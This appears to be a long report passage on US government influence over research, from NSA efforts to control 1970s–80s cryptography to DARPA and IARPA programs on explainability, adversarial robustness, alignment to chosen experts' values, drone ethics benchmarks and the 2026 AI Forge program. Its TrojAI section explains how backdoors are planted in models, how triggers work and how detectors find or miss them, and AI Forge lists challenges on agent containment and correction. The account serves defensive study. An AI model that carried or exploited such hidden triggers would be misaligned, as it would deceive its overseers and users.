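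Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's magazine, draws on the NSA's declassified internal history of the dispute. The agency acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that such papers might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which required a license to export weapons and related technical data. Violators risked two years in prison. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

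Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman in court, but added that if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you." Hellman presented two graduate students' work at Cornell while they stood on stage, and the government took no action.

By then it was probably too late to contain the idea. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. The NSA had even reviewed and approved the NSF grant that Rivest used to develop it. According to the internal history, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Research is hard to screen in advance because the people who propose it don't know what they will find either.

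The law was also weaker than Meyer's letter implied. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) explains that Justice Department lawyers advised the White House in May 1978 that the arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The department never published the opinion, so researchers learned that the government's lawyers largely agreed with them only when a House subcommittee released it in February 1980, almost two years later.

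### Two secrecy orders

The agency had clearer legal authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. On April 21, 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device he had developed with NSF support. The order, which gave no reason or end date, barred him from discussing the device with anyone but federal officials, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

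The order was also nearly impossible to obey. Davida told Congress that he learned of it by telephone while several students were within earshot. It required him to name the people he had sent the technical report to, but his department's secretary might already have mailed the report to anyone who asked for it.

About the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and two other inventors of a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Both cases reached the newspapers, and the Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a mistake by middle managers, because the material was already public. He had personally approved the Nicolai order after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the agency should resolve doubts in favor of security.

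Inman also said that Davida would have received no secrecy order if he had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. This was true, but it meant that the law could suppress an idea in a patent application but not in a paper. The NSA then required a board of senior staff to approve every order. By 1980 it had seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

### Inman's case for restraint

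In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director, and he made his case at greater length in a speech the following January. He argued that academics who studied how to break ciphers might rediscover methods the agency was using, and that foreign governments would then improve their ciphers. They might also publish principles on which American code machines depended. These machines stay in service for a long time. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some equipment still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing systems to last through 2030.

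Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government restrict information about nuclear weapons even if private researchers produce it. As safeguards, he proposed that the restrictions cover only a small core of critical information, that the government have to justify them before a judge, and that anyone who lost money be compensated. But he could not describe the harm in detail without revealing secrets, so outsiders had to take the need for a law on trust. According to the NSA's history, his bill was "dead on arrival" in Congress.

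Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped to win the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now stored and sent valuable data by computer, and that weak commercial ciphers would also threaten national security. Davida doubted that anyone could restrict applications without restricting theory, because a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a cipher machine almost overnight. David Kahn, a historian of codes, pointed out that most military and diplomatic networks already used ciphers that were unbreakable in practice. This weakens Inman's case less than it seems to, because the NSA was evidently still reading some messages.

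Inman later moved much closer to Hellman's view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he had expected, so the damage was smaller than he had feared. After the theft of some designs for the F-35 fighter, he said he would now want strong ciphers to reach companies quickly. The limited damage is weak evidence that publishing sensitive research is safe in general, because it depended on a lack of demand that nobody had predicted.

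### Leonard Adleman's grant

The agency also tried to influence the field through NSF funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's staff replied that they had looked into this almost two years earlier and found no such directive covering research. They agreed only to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals. Three weeks later the NSA thanked them in writing for also agreeing to consider "security implications", though they had not agreed to that.

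In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA start its own unclassified program at universities, with perhaps $2–3 million. The NSF could then cut its support for the same topics. Inman called the idea "most attractive".

On August 14, 1980, an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. The official called it an "interagency matter". Inman telephoned the next day and offered to have the NSA pay for the research. According to Rivest, the work concerned what makes a computation hard or easy, a central question in theoretical computer science. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected.

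Inman told *Science* that the proposal had simply looked like a good one to fund. According to Wallerstein, Inman gave another reason in his letters to the NSF about Adleman's and Rivest's proposals, which was that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security.

After *Science* and the *New York Times* reported the story, the NSF approved Adleman's grant in December. But the award required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to this language, and Rivest did not receive his own grant until September 1981, after the university negotiated different wording.

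The NSA therefore failed to take over the research, but its intervention led to a secrecy clause in a civilian grant. Adleman was in a strong position because he was well known and another agency was willing to fund him. Less prominent researchers may have had fewer choices. According to the NSA's history, Inman also persuaded the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Since rejected proposals seldom become public, it is hard to tell how much cryptographic research this prevented.

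### Voluntary review

Inman's appeal for a dialogue led the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to convene a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, and accepted as a working assumption that some publications could harm national security. It rejected a compulsory system and in 1981 recommended a trial with these rules:

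- The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which topics it wants to review.
- It invites authors to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
- It replies promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes, cuts or delays it wants.
- An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
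- Authors and publishers are free to ignore the NSA's requests or stay out of the system altogether.

Davida, the only member to dissent, thought that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review and that the NSA would cite the group's report to support controls.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these rules, by Wallerstein's count. It raised security concerns about two, and both were settled to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce, quoting a 1982 book on the NSA, says researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. That seems exaggerated, given that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. But MIT had already been sending the NSA all its cryptography papers, so the count may overstate how many researchers began submitting papers because of the new rules.

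Two problems in 46 papers could mean that dangerous results were rare, or that researchers who expected trouble did not submit their papers. NSA officials worried about the second possibility, fearing that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. They also disliked having journals review a manuscript while the agency was still reading it. The review system lasted about a decade before it "fell apart," in Inman's words, as uses for cryptography multiplied.

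Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography case would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one agency that understood their work and used it directly. AI research is a far larger field.

### What secrecy had hidden

Inman told Congress in 1980 that none of the ideas academics had published were new to the government and its collaborators. He could not prove this claim at the time, but later disclosures support part of it.

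| Method | Discovered in secret | Published by outsiders | Secret work revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption, as an idea | 1970, James Ellis | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 1997 |
| A practical system much like RSA | 1973, Clifford Cocks | 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM | About 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir | 1994 |

Ellis and Cocks worked for GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Their secret gave Britain a lead of only four to six years, because the American academics found the same methods independently. The public may have lost a few years' use of public keys, though the slow computers of the early 1970s would have limited the keys' value. The methods were public after 1977, so the remaining twenty years of secrecy hid little except that GCHQ had found them first. Ellis died shortly before the announcement.

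Differential cryptanalysis was a more useful secret because it is a way of breaking ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. In a weak cipher, some differences between the results appear more often than they would by chance, and these patterns reveal parts of the key.

IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis when they developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and which banks used widely. The NSA apparently knew of the attack too. Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) describes safeguards that the IBM team built in from the beginning. Because of them, the attack needs more than a million gigabytes of messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith had a stake in the cipher's reputation because he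 helped design it, but Biham and Shamir had also found it surprisingly resistant.

Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret for some sixteen years presumably helped the NSA read messages in weaker foreign ciphers, though the public record does not show how many. The secrecy also left other designers unprepared for the method, and Biham and Shamir used it to break several of their ciphers. They also found that small changes to DES could make it much weaker, so an outsider who distrusted the design and tried to improve it could easily have made it worse.

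Academic cryptographers had good reasons to distrust the NSA. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the agency had the expertise to analyze the cipher when IBM submitted it. The NSA had also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so removing eight made trying every key 256 times easier. In 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs calls that statement misleading, if not incorrect. Inman has since explained that the agency wanted a cipher that would protect companies from competitors, but not from a government determined and able to break it.

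The standard was probably the NSA's most effective control over public cryptography. Companies hesitated to use ciphers the government had not approved, so the agency could limit the security of products without stopping anyone from publishing a better design.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In the early 1980s, officials worried more broadly that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences panel found that universities contributed little to the losses. The White House still issued National Security Study Directive 14-82 that December, ordering a review to produce a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. The policy that followed almost three years later was much more favorable to open research.

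National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science or engineering whose results researchers normally publish and share widely with other scientists. The directive distinguishes it from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results organizations ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons.

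The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify the information. An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before awarding a grant or contract, and review the work periodically afterward. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

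That last exception is large. Davida's research was federally funded and done at a university, so it would probably have counted as fundamental, but the directive would not have prevented the order against him because the Invention Secrecy Act is a statute. The arms export rules also rest on a statute. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the text and its cover memorandum left a loophole for further controls.

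The definition is also somewhat circular, because it depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish the results. If a contract requires the sponsor's approval before publication, officials can argue that the work isn't fundamental and so isn't protected. The AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a memorandum in which the Pentagon reaffirmed the policy for research under contract. But a later president could withdraw the directive, and its rule on classification does not cover research that an AI company funds with its own money.

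## DARPA programs on explanation, robustness and human values, 2017–2026

From 2017 onward, American defense and intelligence agencies funded research on several problems that alignment researchers also study, including how to explain a model's decisions and make the model act on someone's values. They did little to keep this research secret. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals for the program closest to alignment, describes the work as basic research that should not need even controlled unclassified information (unclassified material that government rules restrict). Contractors published papers and released code. The programs are therefore better evidence of how defense funding affects the choice of problems and methods than of how it affects secrecy.

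### Explanations for analysts and operators

DARPA announced its Explainable AI program, XAI, in 2016, and the teams began work in May 2017. By then the best image classifiers were neural networks, whose decisions were hard to explain. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe two kinds of user who needed explanations. An intelligence analyst whose software flags activity in a large dataset has to decide whether to report it. An operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle has to know when it is likely to fail. DARPA wanted both kinds of user to know when to trust the system.

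Eleven teams developed the technology. Some altered neural networks to learn features people could recognize, or used other kinds of model that are easier to follow. Others treated a finished model as a black box and fitted a simpler one to its behavior. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. In the first phase the developers chose their own test problems, which the builders of Strategic Computing's land vehicle had not been free to do.

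DARPA judged explanations by their effect on people. Participants did a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, or with a standard AI system that could not produce explanations. Researchers then measured participants' satisfaction, their performance on the task, and whether they could predict what the system would do next. The prediction test matters because people might be satisfied with a reassuring but false explanation. However, a simplified, inaccurate account of the model could still pass that test.

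*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how one team tested its explanations of an AI helper in a small game built in StarCraft II. Participants played first alone, then with the helper, and finally with the helper and explanations of its actions. They could choose when to use the helper, so they had a reason to learn its weaknesses. The team found it hard to explain a very technical system in non-technical language, and attributed this to DARPA's decision to aim explanations at users rather than AI developers.

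In slides from July 2021, DARPA's Matt Turek summarized user studies with about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for them to be useful, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. In one study of collapsed lungs, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the patient's condition. By XAI's standard this was a success, because the radiologists had learned how the algorithm behaved. Turek gave no effect sizes for most of these findings, so how much the explanations helped is unclear.

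It is also hard to say how much of today's research on model internals descends from XAI. The program did not start that research, since Gunning and Aha mention earlier work that visualized the layers of image networks and linked concepts to individual nodes. But some XAI teams did study model internals. Charles River Analytics, for example, searched networks for internal representations of concepts that users had named, then added and removed the concepts to see what changed. Interpretability researchers now run experiments with a similar logic.

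Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations step by step, developed mainly in companies. Chris Olah and colleagues did much of the work at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research contributed later. Their usual audience was other researchers who wanted to know what a model was doing. DARPA's XAI program probably had more influence on the separate literature about explaining decisions to users. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reports that most methods in that literature produce explanations after the fact and often struggle to make a model transparent. Tracing the careers of XAI's students would give firmer evidence of the program's influence. But the company research went ahead during the same years, so XAI evidently did not pull the whole field toward explanations for users. DARPA has since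 moved closer to the companies' subject with AI Forge, its 2026 program on interpretability, control and robustness.

### Deceptive inputs and hidden triggers

Schell's objection to tiger teams also applies to models that seem to withstand deceptive inputs. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares evaluating a defense to proving a theorem and notes that stronger attacks later broke most published defenses.

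DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, in early 2019. Existing defenses did not work against new attacks, and *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) reports that DARPA wanted defenses against several kinds of attack and ways to measure them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) lists a virtual testbed, a toolbox and a benchmarking dataset as GARD's results. All three help researchers discover when a defense doesn't work. Given the field's record of failed defenses, they were probably more useful than another defense would have been.

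IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, started a related program, TrojAI, on backdoors, or trojans, that an attacker plants in a model during or after training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark in an image, and then does what the attacker wants. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that IARPA concentrated on inspecting finished models because organizations often get models from someone else and can't see how they were trained.

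The contractors began work in 2020. Test teams planted triggers in models for images, text and other uses, and evaluated the contractors' detectors on withheld models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, hosted a public leaderboard, and IARPA made datasets available to outsiders. Fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped.

Two detection methods did well. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is fast and works best on small models, because the traces of a trojan are too faint in large ones. The other, trigger inversion, works backward to find an input that sets off the bad behavior. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the competition. A separate XAI team found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people who didn't plant a backdoor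 could still exploit it.

The program left the harder problems open. Contractors could weaken a trojan but could not be sure they had removed it. Methods for images often failed on text. For large language models, Reese and colleagues call the situation a "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

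TrojAI is relevant to alignment because alignment researchers worry about models that behave well in tests and badly afterward, and a planted trojan gives them a known example on which to try out detectors. The analogy is imperfect because the behavior they fear most would arise without anyone planting it. However, TrojAI's researchers also found "natural" trojans, which models develop on their own by learning a false shortcut, such as expecting cows to stand on grass. Some of the program's methods can help find these too. An intelligence agency's practical worry thus led to research of general use, much as the Pentagon's interest in nuclear tests had done for seismology.

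### Triage by a chosen expert's values

Experienced combat medics sometimes disagree about which casualty to treat first. Developers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, which is impossible when people can't agree on what is correct. The In the Moment program, which DARPA (2022) announced in March 2022 with Turek as its manager, compares the system with trusted people instead. DARPA's call sought software that could make triage decisions with no human involved, and it excluded approaches that needed a person to make the difficult ones.

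The call sets out a way to measure alignment:

1. Researchers choose attributes that affect difficult decisions, such as willingness to take risks.
2. They write scenarios with questions, called probes, whose answers reveal those attributes. A probe usually offers a few fixed choices.
3. A small pool of trusted experts, perhaps three to five, answer independently. Each expert's answers give a position in an "attribute space", which has one dimension for each attribute.
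4. The AI system answers the same probes. Its alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close its position is to the experts' positions.

This procedure does not require the experts to agree. If they form several clusters, the system only has to match the largest one in the first phase. In the second phase, it has to match a single person.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set of triage scenarios in which each answer shows a high or low level of one of six attributes. One was "moral desert", the view that people who are to blame for a situation deserve less help. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief is more seriously injured than a bystander who tried to stop the theft. An ordinary language model treated the thief first, but chose the bystander when prompted to give moral desert a high weight.

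Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a less direct method. Kitware had a language model rate how strongly each option expressed an attribute, then used simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. If an expert's target for moral desert is 0.8, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.2 and treating the bystander first at 0.9, the distances are 0.6 and 0.1, so the system chooses to treat the bystander first. This makes it easy to see why the system made its choice, provided the ratings are sound.

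McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. By this time the program measured four attributes: how far people favored patients who were not to blame, favored members of their own unit, protected themselves, and searched for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they had. Participants answered probes and then rated AI systems that were aligned to their answers to different degrees.

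People trusted a system more if its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Participants chose an aligned system over a baseline that had no information about their attributes 85 percent of the time, which matched DARPA's target for the second phase. Neither result shows that the aligned system made better decisions for patients, since people may like a machine because it agrees with them. Participants also chose only between two machines, so the 85 percent figure does not show that they would prefer the aligned system to a human medic.

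In its call for In the Moment, DARPA explicitly wanted a system that could be adjusted to military rules of engagement and commanders' intentions, which vary and can change quickly. It contrasted this with self-driving cars, whose developers can settle on one set of priorities in advance. Its example was a colonel in charge of a field hospital, who would be responsible for the machine's decisions and would want it to decide as he or she would. The program thus used value learning's method of inferring values from choices for a goal closer to intent alignment.

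Aligning a system with a chosen person is attractive because the person who answers for a decision also shapes it, but the score cannot show whether that person's values are bad. A system aligned with an officer who strongly favors his or her own unit would treat that unit's members first, although the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. DARPA (2023) reports that it paid the University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses for ethical and legal advice. The target did not include patients' values, though McVay and colleagues suggest an AI advocate for patients as a future use.

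In the Moment probably influenced which problems researchers chose to study. Kitware says that it and its university partners produced 60 related publications, including nine at one leading language conference and five at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Without DARPA, many of these researchers might still have worked on "pluralistic alignment", the study of how AI can respect differing values, but they would have had less reason to concentrate on matching a system to one chosen decision-maker. The program's second phase, which began in April 2025, extended the method to cybersecurity.

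### Scoring a drone's ethics

The two-year program Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) took its target from an institution rather than from individuals. DARPA wanted benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a military task and for an autonomous system's readiness to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024. ExecutiveGov lists Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales among the winners. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes the New South Wales work as a joint effort with Arizona State University.

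The values came from the Pentagon's principles for AI. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, lists these as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, a goal alignment researchers share. None of the five principles covers whether a mission is justified. The program had ethical and legal advisers, but its contractors' task was to measure performance against military values, not choose them.

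*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail how such a benchmark can work. DARPA funded the research, and the team included people from Kitware, though the paper does not connect the work to ASIMOV by name. The team broke the Pentagon's five principles into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone recognized a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that showed it. Each has a difficulty from 0 to 100. For recognizing vehicles, the paper's examples of factors that affect difficulty are rain, fog, altitude and the number of hours from noon.

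These factors make the task visually difficult, which isn't the same as making it morally difficult. The method also rates the whole test by its lowest factor, to avoid giving a system too much credit. In the example, a flight through the thickest fog would rate only 10 if there were no rain. Users can change the tables, and other scenarios vary the number of civilians and their distance from the target.

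The scoring has another odd consequence. A behavior's score is the lowest difficulty among the tests the system passed, and a separate "confidence" figure gives the share of tests it passed. In the researchers' example, a drone takes one easy and one hard test in each of two runs.

| | Easy test (difficulty 30) | Hard test (difficulty 80) | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Passed | Passed | 30 | 100% |
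| Run 2 | Failed | Passed | 80 | 50% |

Failing the easy test raises the score, which could badly mislead a buyer who asked for a single number. Anyone who read both figures would notice the failure.

Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simple drone program that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 simulated configurations. The drone recognized people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test of mission success alone. But it also kept marking targets near civilians, even in easy conditions, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

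Such a test can find a drone that ignores bystanders, but it can't determine how much risk to them is acceptable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which proposes benchmarks for military language models, makes the same point about moral responsibility and lawful action. Peggy Wu, a scientist at the ASIMOV contractor RTX, told The New Republic that "the idea of doubt for us is really more like probability". Probability can express a drone's uncertainty about whether a shape is a child, but doubt about whether to attack at all is much harder to test with a benchmark.

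### One small problem

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman studied how the Pentagon's requests for research fit together across programs. They began with 46,175 federal grant solicitations from late 2007 to late 2023, of which 9,292 came from the Defense Department. Keeping only the PDF files left 7,187 documents. They made these searchable, grouped solicitations with nearly identical titles to find recurring programs, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. Then they closely read selected calls, including three recurring basic research programs and a set of DARPA calls that mention AI.

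"Basic Research, Lethal Effects: Military AI Research Funding as Enlistment" identifies a pattern in Defense Department funding calls that it names "one small problem". A call praises a method's success, points to a limitation that matters to the military, and asks for research to overcome it. Each round of funding leaves a limitation that can justify the next. In 2021, for example, one call praised reinforcement learning for its "dramatic success" at games such as Go but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. Another, from 2020, cited self-driving cars as evidence for machine learning while acknowledging that tiny changes in conditions could easily make it fail.

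The programs on explanation and robustness fit this pattern. Gunning and Aha open their account of XAI with the "dramatic success" of machine learning and the systems' inability to explain their decisions. The TrojAI report recommends more investment in AI security because the program's detectors are no longer adequate for language models. But both problems were real, and an unsolved problem is an ordinary reason to continue research. Widder and colleagues did not compare the military calls with civilian ones. Civilian calls very likely follow the same pattern, since a funder has to argue both that a method is promising and that work remains.

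They also argue that the label "basic research" hides military purposes from the researchers who accept the money. One fellowship is open to "blue sky" proposals, but applicants are asked to relate them to national security. A basic research call on laser sensing mentions aiming artillery as a possible use of the results. A program's emphasis could also shift. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic included using brain–machine interfaces to help soldiers recover from brain injuries. Later versions included using such interfaces to connect soldiers with AI, and studying the brain to inspire new AI.

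The solicitations are good evidence of what the Pentagon hoped to get, but much weaker evidence of what researchers did. Widder and colleagues say that solicitations are aspirational and that studying the contracts would deepen their analysis. As with the Stanford contracts, a call may change only how a professor describes the work. Widder and colleagues also chose the calls for close reading to illustrate their argument and did not count how often the pattern occurred. They are open critics of American militarism, which doesn't make their examples wrong but is a reason to want that count.

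The timing of the calls for proposals suggests that influence often ran from researchers to military funders. Techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became prominent among academics. In 2017 and 2018, some calls dismissed deep learning for its "crippling fragility", and several prohibited proposals from using it. A few years later the Pentagon was treating AI as inevitable, though researchers had not fixed the fragility. Companies and academics had kept working on deep learning despite the early hostility, which suggests that military calls did not control the field. Widder and colleagues accept that influence ran in both directions and call this "mutual enlistment".

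## AI Forge: the 2026 program on interpretability, control and robustness

In June 2026 DARPA published fifteen research challenges and invited American universities to work on them in a program called AI Forge. The challenges covered interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which are the names alignment researchers themselves use for these topics. Most of the list would look familiar to those researchers. But defense officials and AI companies had agreed on it between them, and they assumed some things that alignment researchers still dispute.

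### Who wrote the agenda

The program goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead research on the three topics with help from two civilian agencies. While the plan was being prepared, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* recommended that the government make such research a priority and suggested a role for DARPA. It isn't clear that the paper influenced the plan, but it shows that some policy analysts outside the Pentagon wanted DARPA's help before the agency had offered it.

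DARPA turned the topics into research questions at a workshop in January 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that contains the fifteen challenges, eight leading AI companies took part, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's description of the workshop does not mention university researchers, who will do the work. In the 1960s, by contrast, ARPA's favored researchers largely set their own agenda. AI Forge belongs to an office that again uses the 1960s name, IPTO. Academics may gain more influence over later versions of the list, because DARPA plans to revise it every six months and has asked universities to rank the three topics by interest.

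DARPA argues that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff and so remain "underfunded and under-explored". This is plausible for some of them, such as keeping an AI agent from carrying secrets between networks, but less convincing for interpretability, which several AI companies have studied for years. The argument also fits the pattern that Widder and colleagues found in earlier calls, since DARPA praises the "breathtaking pace" of commercial AI and then points to a gap that matters to the military. The program is unusual among the cases here because redirection is one of its stated aims: DARPA hopes to "steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities needed for national security.

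The National Science Foundation (NSF) developed AI Forge jointly with DARPA. The other civilian partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests companies' models for national security risks. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes developing evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. (The center's new name follows a September 2026 order by President Trump that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.)

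The NSF is a civilian sponsor of AI Forge, but the program's agenda is hardly civilian. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, lists thirteen government sponsors on its page *About AI Forge*, and eleven of them are defense or intelligence bodies. In the NSF's own announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, one of its assistant directors, welcomed "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community". When the NSA offered to fund Leonard Adleman's research in 1980, he could refuse because the NSF was a separate source of money, whereas in AI Forge the civilian sponsors share one list of problems with the defense and intelligence bodies.

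### A year to show results

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. But the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, including overhead. Riverside Research, which administers the program, passes five-page proposals to a Governing Council. The Council decides which teams may pitch in person, picks the winners, and watches a demonstration of their results twelve months later.

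A year is short even for DARPA, whose projects typically run for several. It suits a team that already has a promising method and needs engineers and computing power to develop it. It suits a theorist much less, because nobody can promise to prove a theorem within a year. The deadline could therefore influence methods as much as the list of challenges influences topics, just as public demonstrations influenced the methods used for the autonomous land vehicle.

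The access DARPA offers to the companies' models, and to computing power that few universities can afford, may attract academics more than the money does. Teams leave cloud costs out of their main budget. In the launch statement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge describes research that needs both a company's scale and a university's depth.

Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Researchers on a work visa may serve as technical lead, according to GovSignals, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch. These rules probably matter more for alignment than they would for a purely American field, since many alignment researchers live outside the United States or came there to study.

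Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. A university with five interested groups must therefore choose among them before DARPA sees any proposal. Historians who later study the projects AI Forge rejected will miss those that universities never submitted.

The terms favor openness. Projects must qualify as fundamental research, and DARPA wants teams to release what they produce under a permissive open-source license. It told universities that would not share intellectual property not to apply. But DARPA also asked every university whether it could handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) and classified research, and which contract terms, such as publication restrictions, usually delay its signature. The answers give DARPA a list of universities that could take on restricted work later, though the questions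 don't show that it means to restrict the results.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses, and the first cycle had closed by late August. By early December 2026 DARPA had not publicly announced any winners, though the chosen universities may have been negotiating their contracts. Any claim about how AI Forge will affect research is therefore a forecast. If all 129 institutions on the program's list applied and ten won, about one in thirteen would get funding. The others would still have spent some weeks fitting their ideas to DARPA's challenges.

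### What the fifteen challenges ask for

DARPA lists five challenges under each topic. Grouping them by what a team would have to deliver gives a slightly different picture.

| What a team would deliver | The challenges |
|---|---|
| Explanations of what a system did | Internal causes of a decision; failures that build up over many steps; automated explanations; an agent's plans and actions |
| Ways to keep a system to its operator's intent | Models that know when to ask for help; containment of agents; correction of agents while they run |
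| Defenses against attackers | Corrupted training data; attacks that adapt; hijacked members of a team of agents; attacks on systems that keep learning |
| Evidence for people who approve systems | Evaluation of AI-made science; records of where each component came from; tests that predict performance; benchmarks for robustness |

The last row applies to all three of DARPA's topics. The customers include the officials who must certify a system before anyone may use it, and they need documentation they can keep on file.

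DARPA's earlier XAI program used tests that a simple but false account of a model could pass, and the new interpretability challenges correct this weakness. DARPA now wants testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision, which is close to the aim of mechanistic interpretability. It also warns that fluent but wrong automated explanations could lead people to trust a system too much. But DARPA still wants to measure success with "mission-relevant benchmarks", and a correct explanation that no operator can use might do badly on them.

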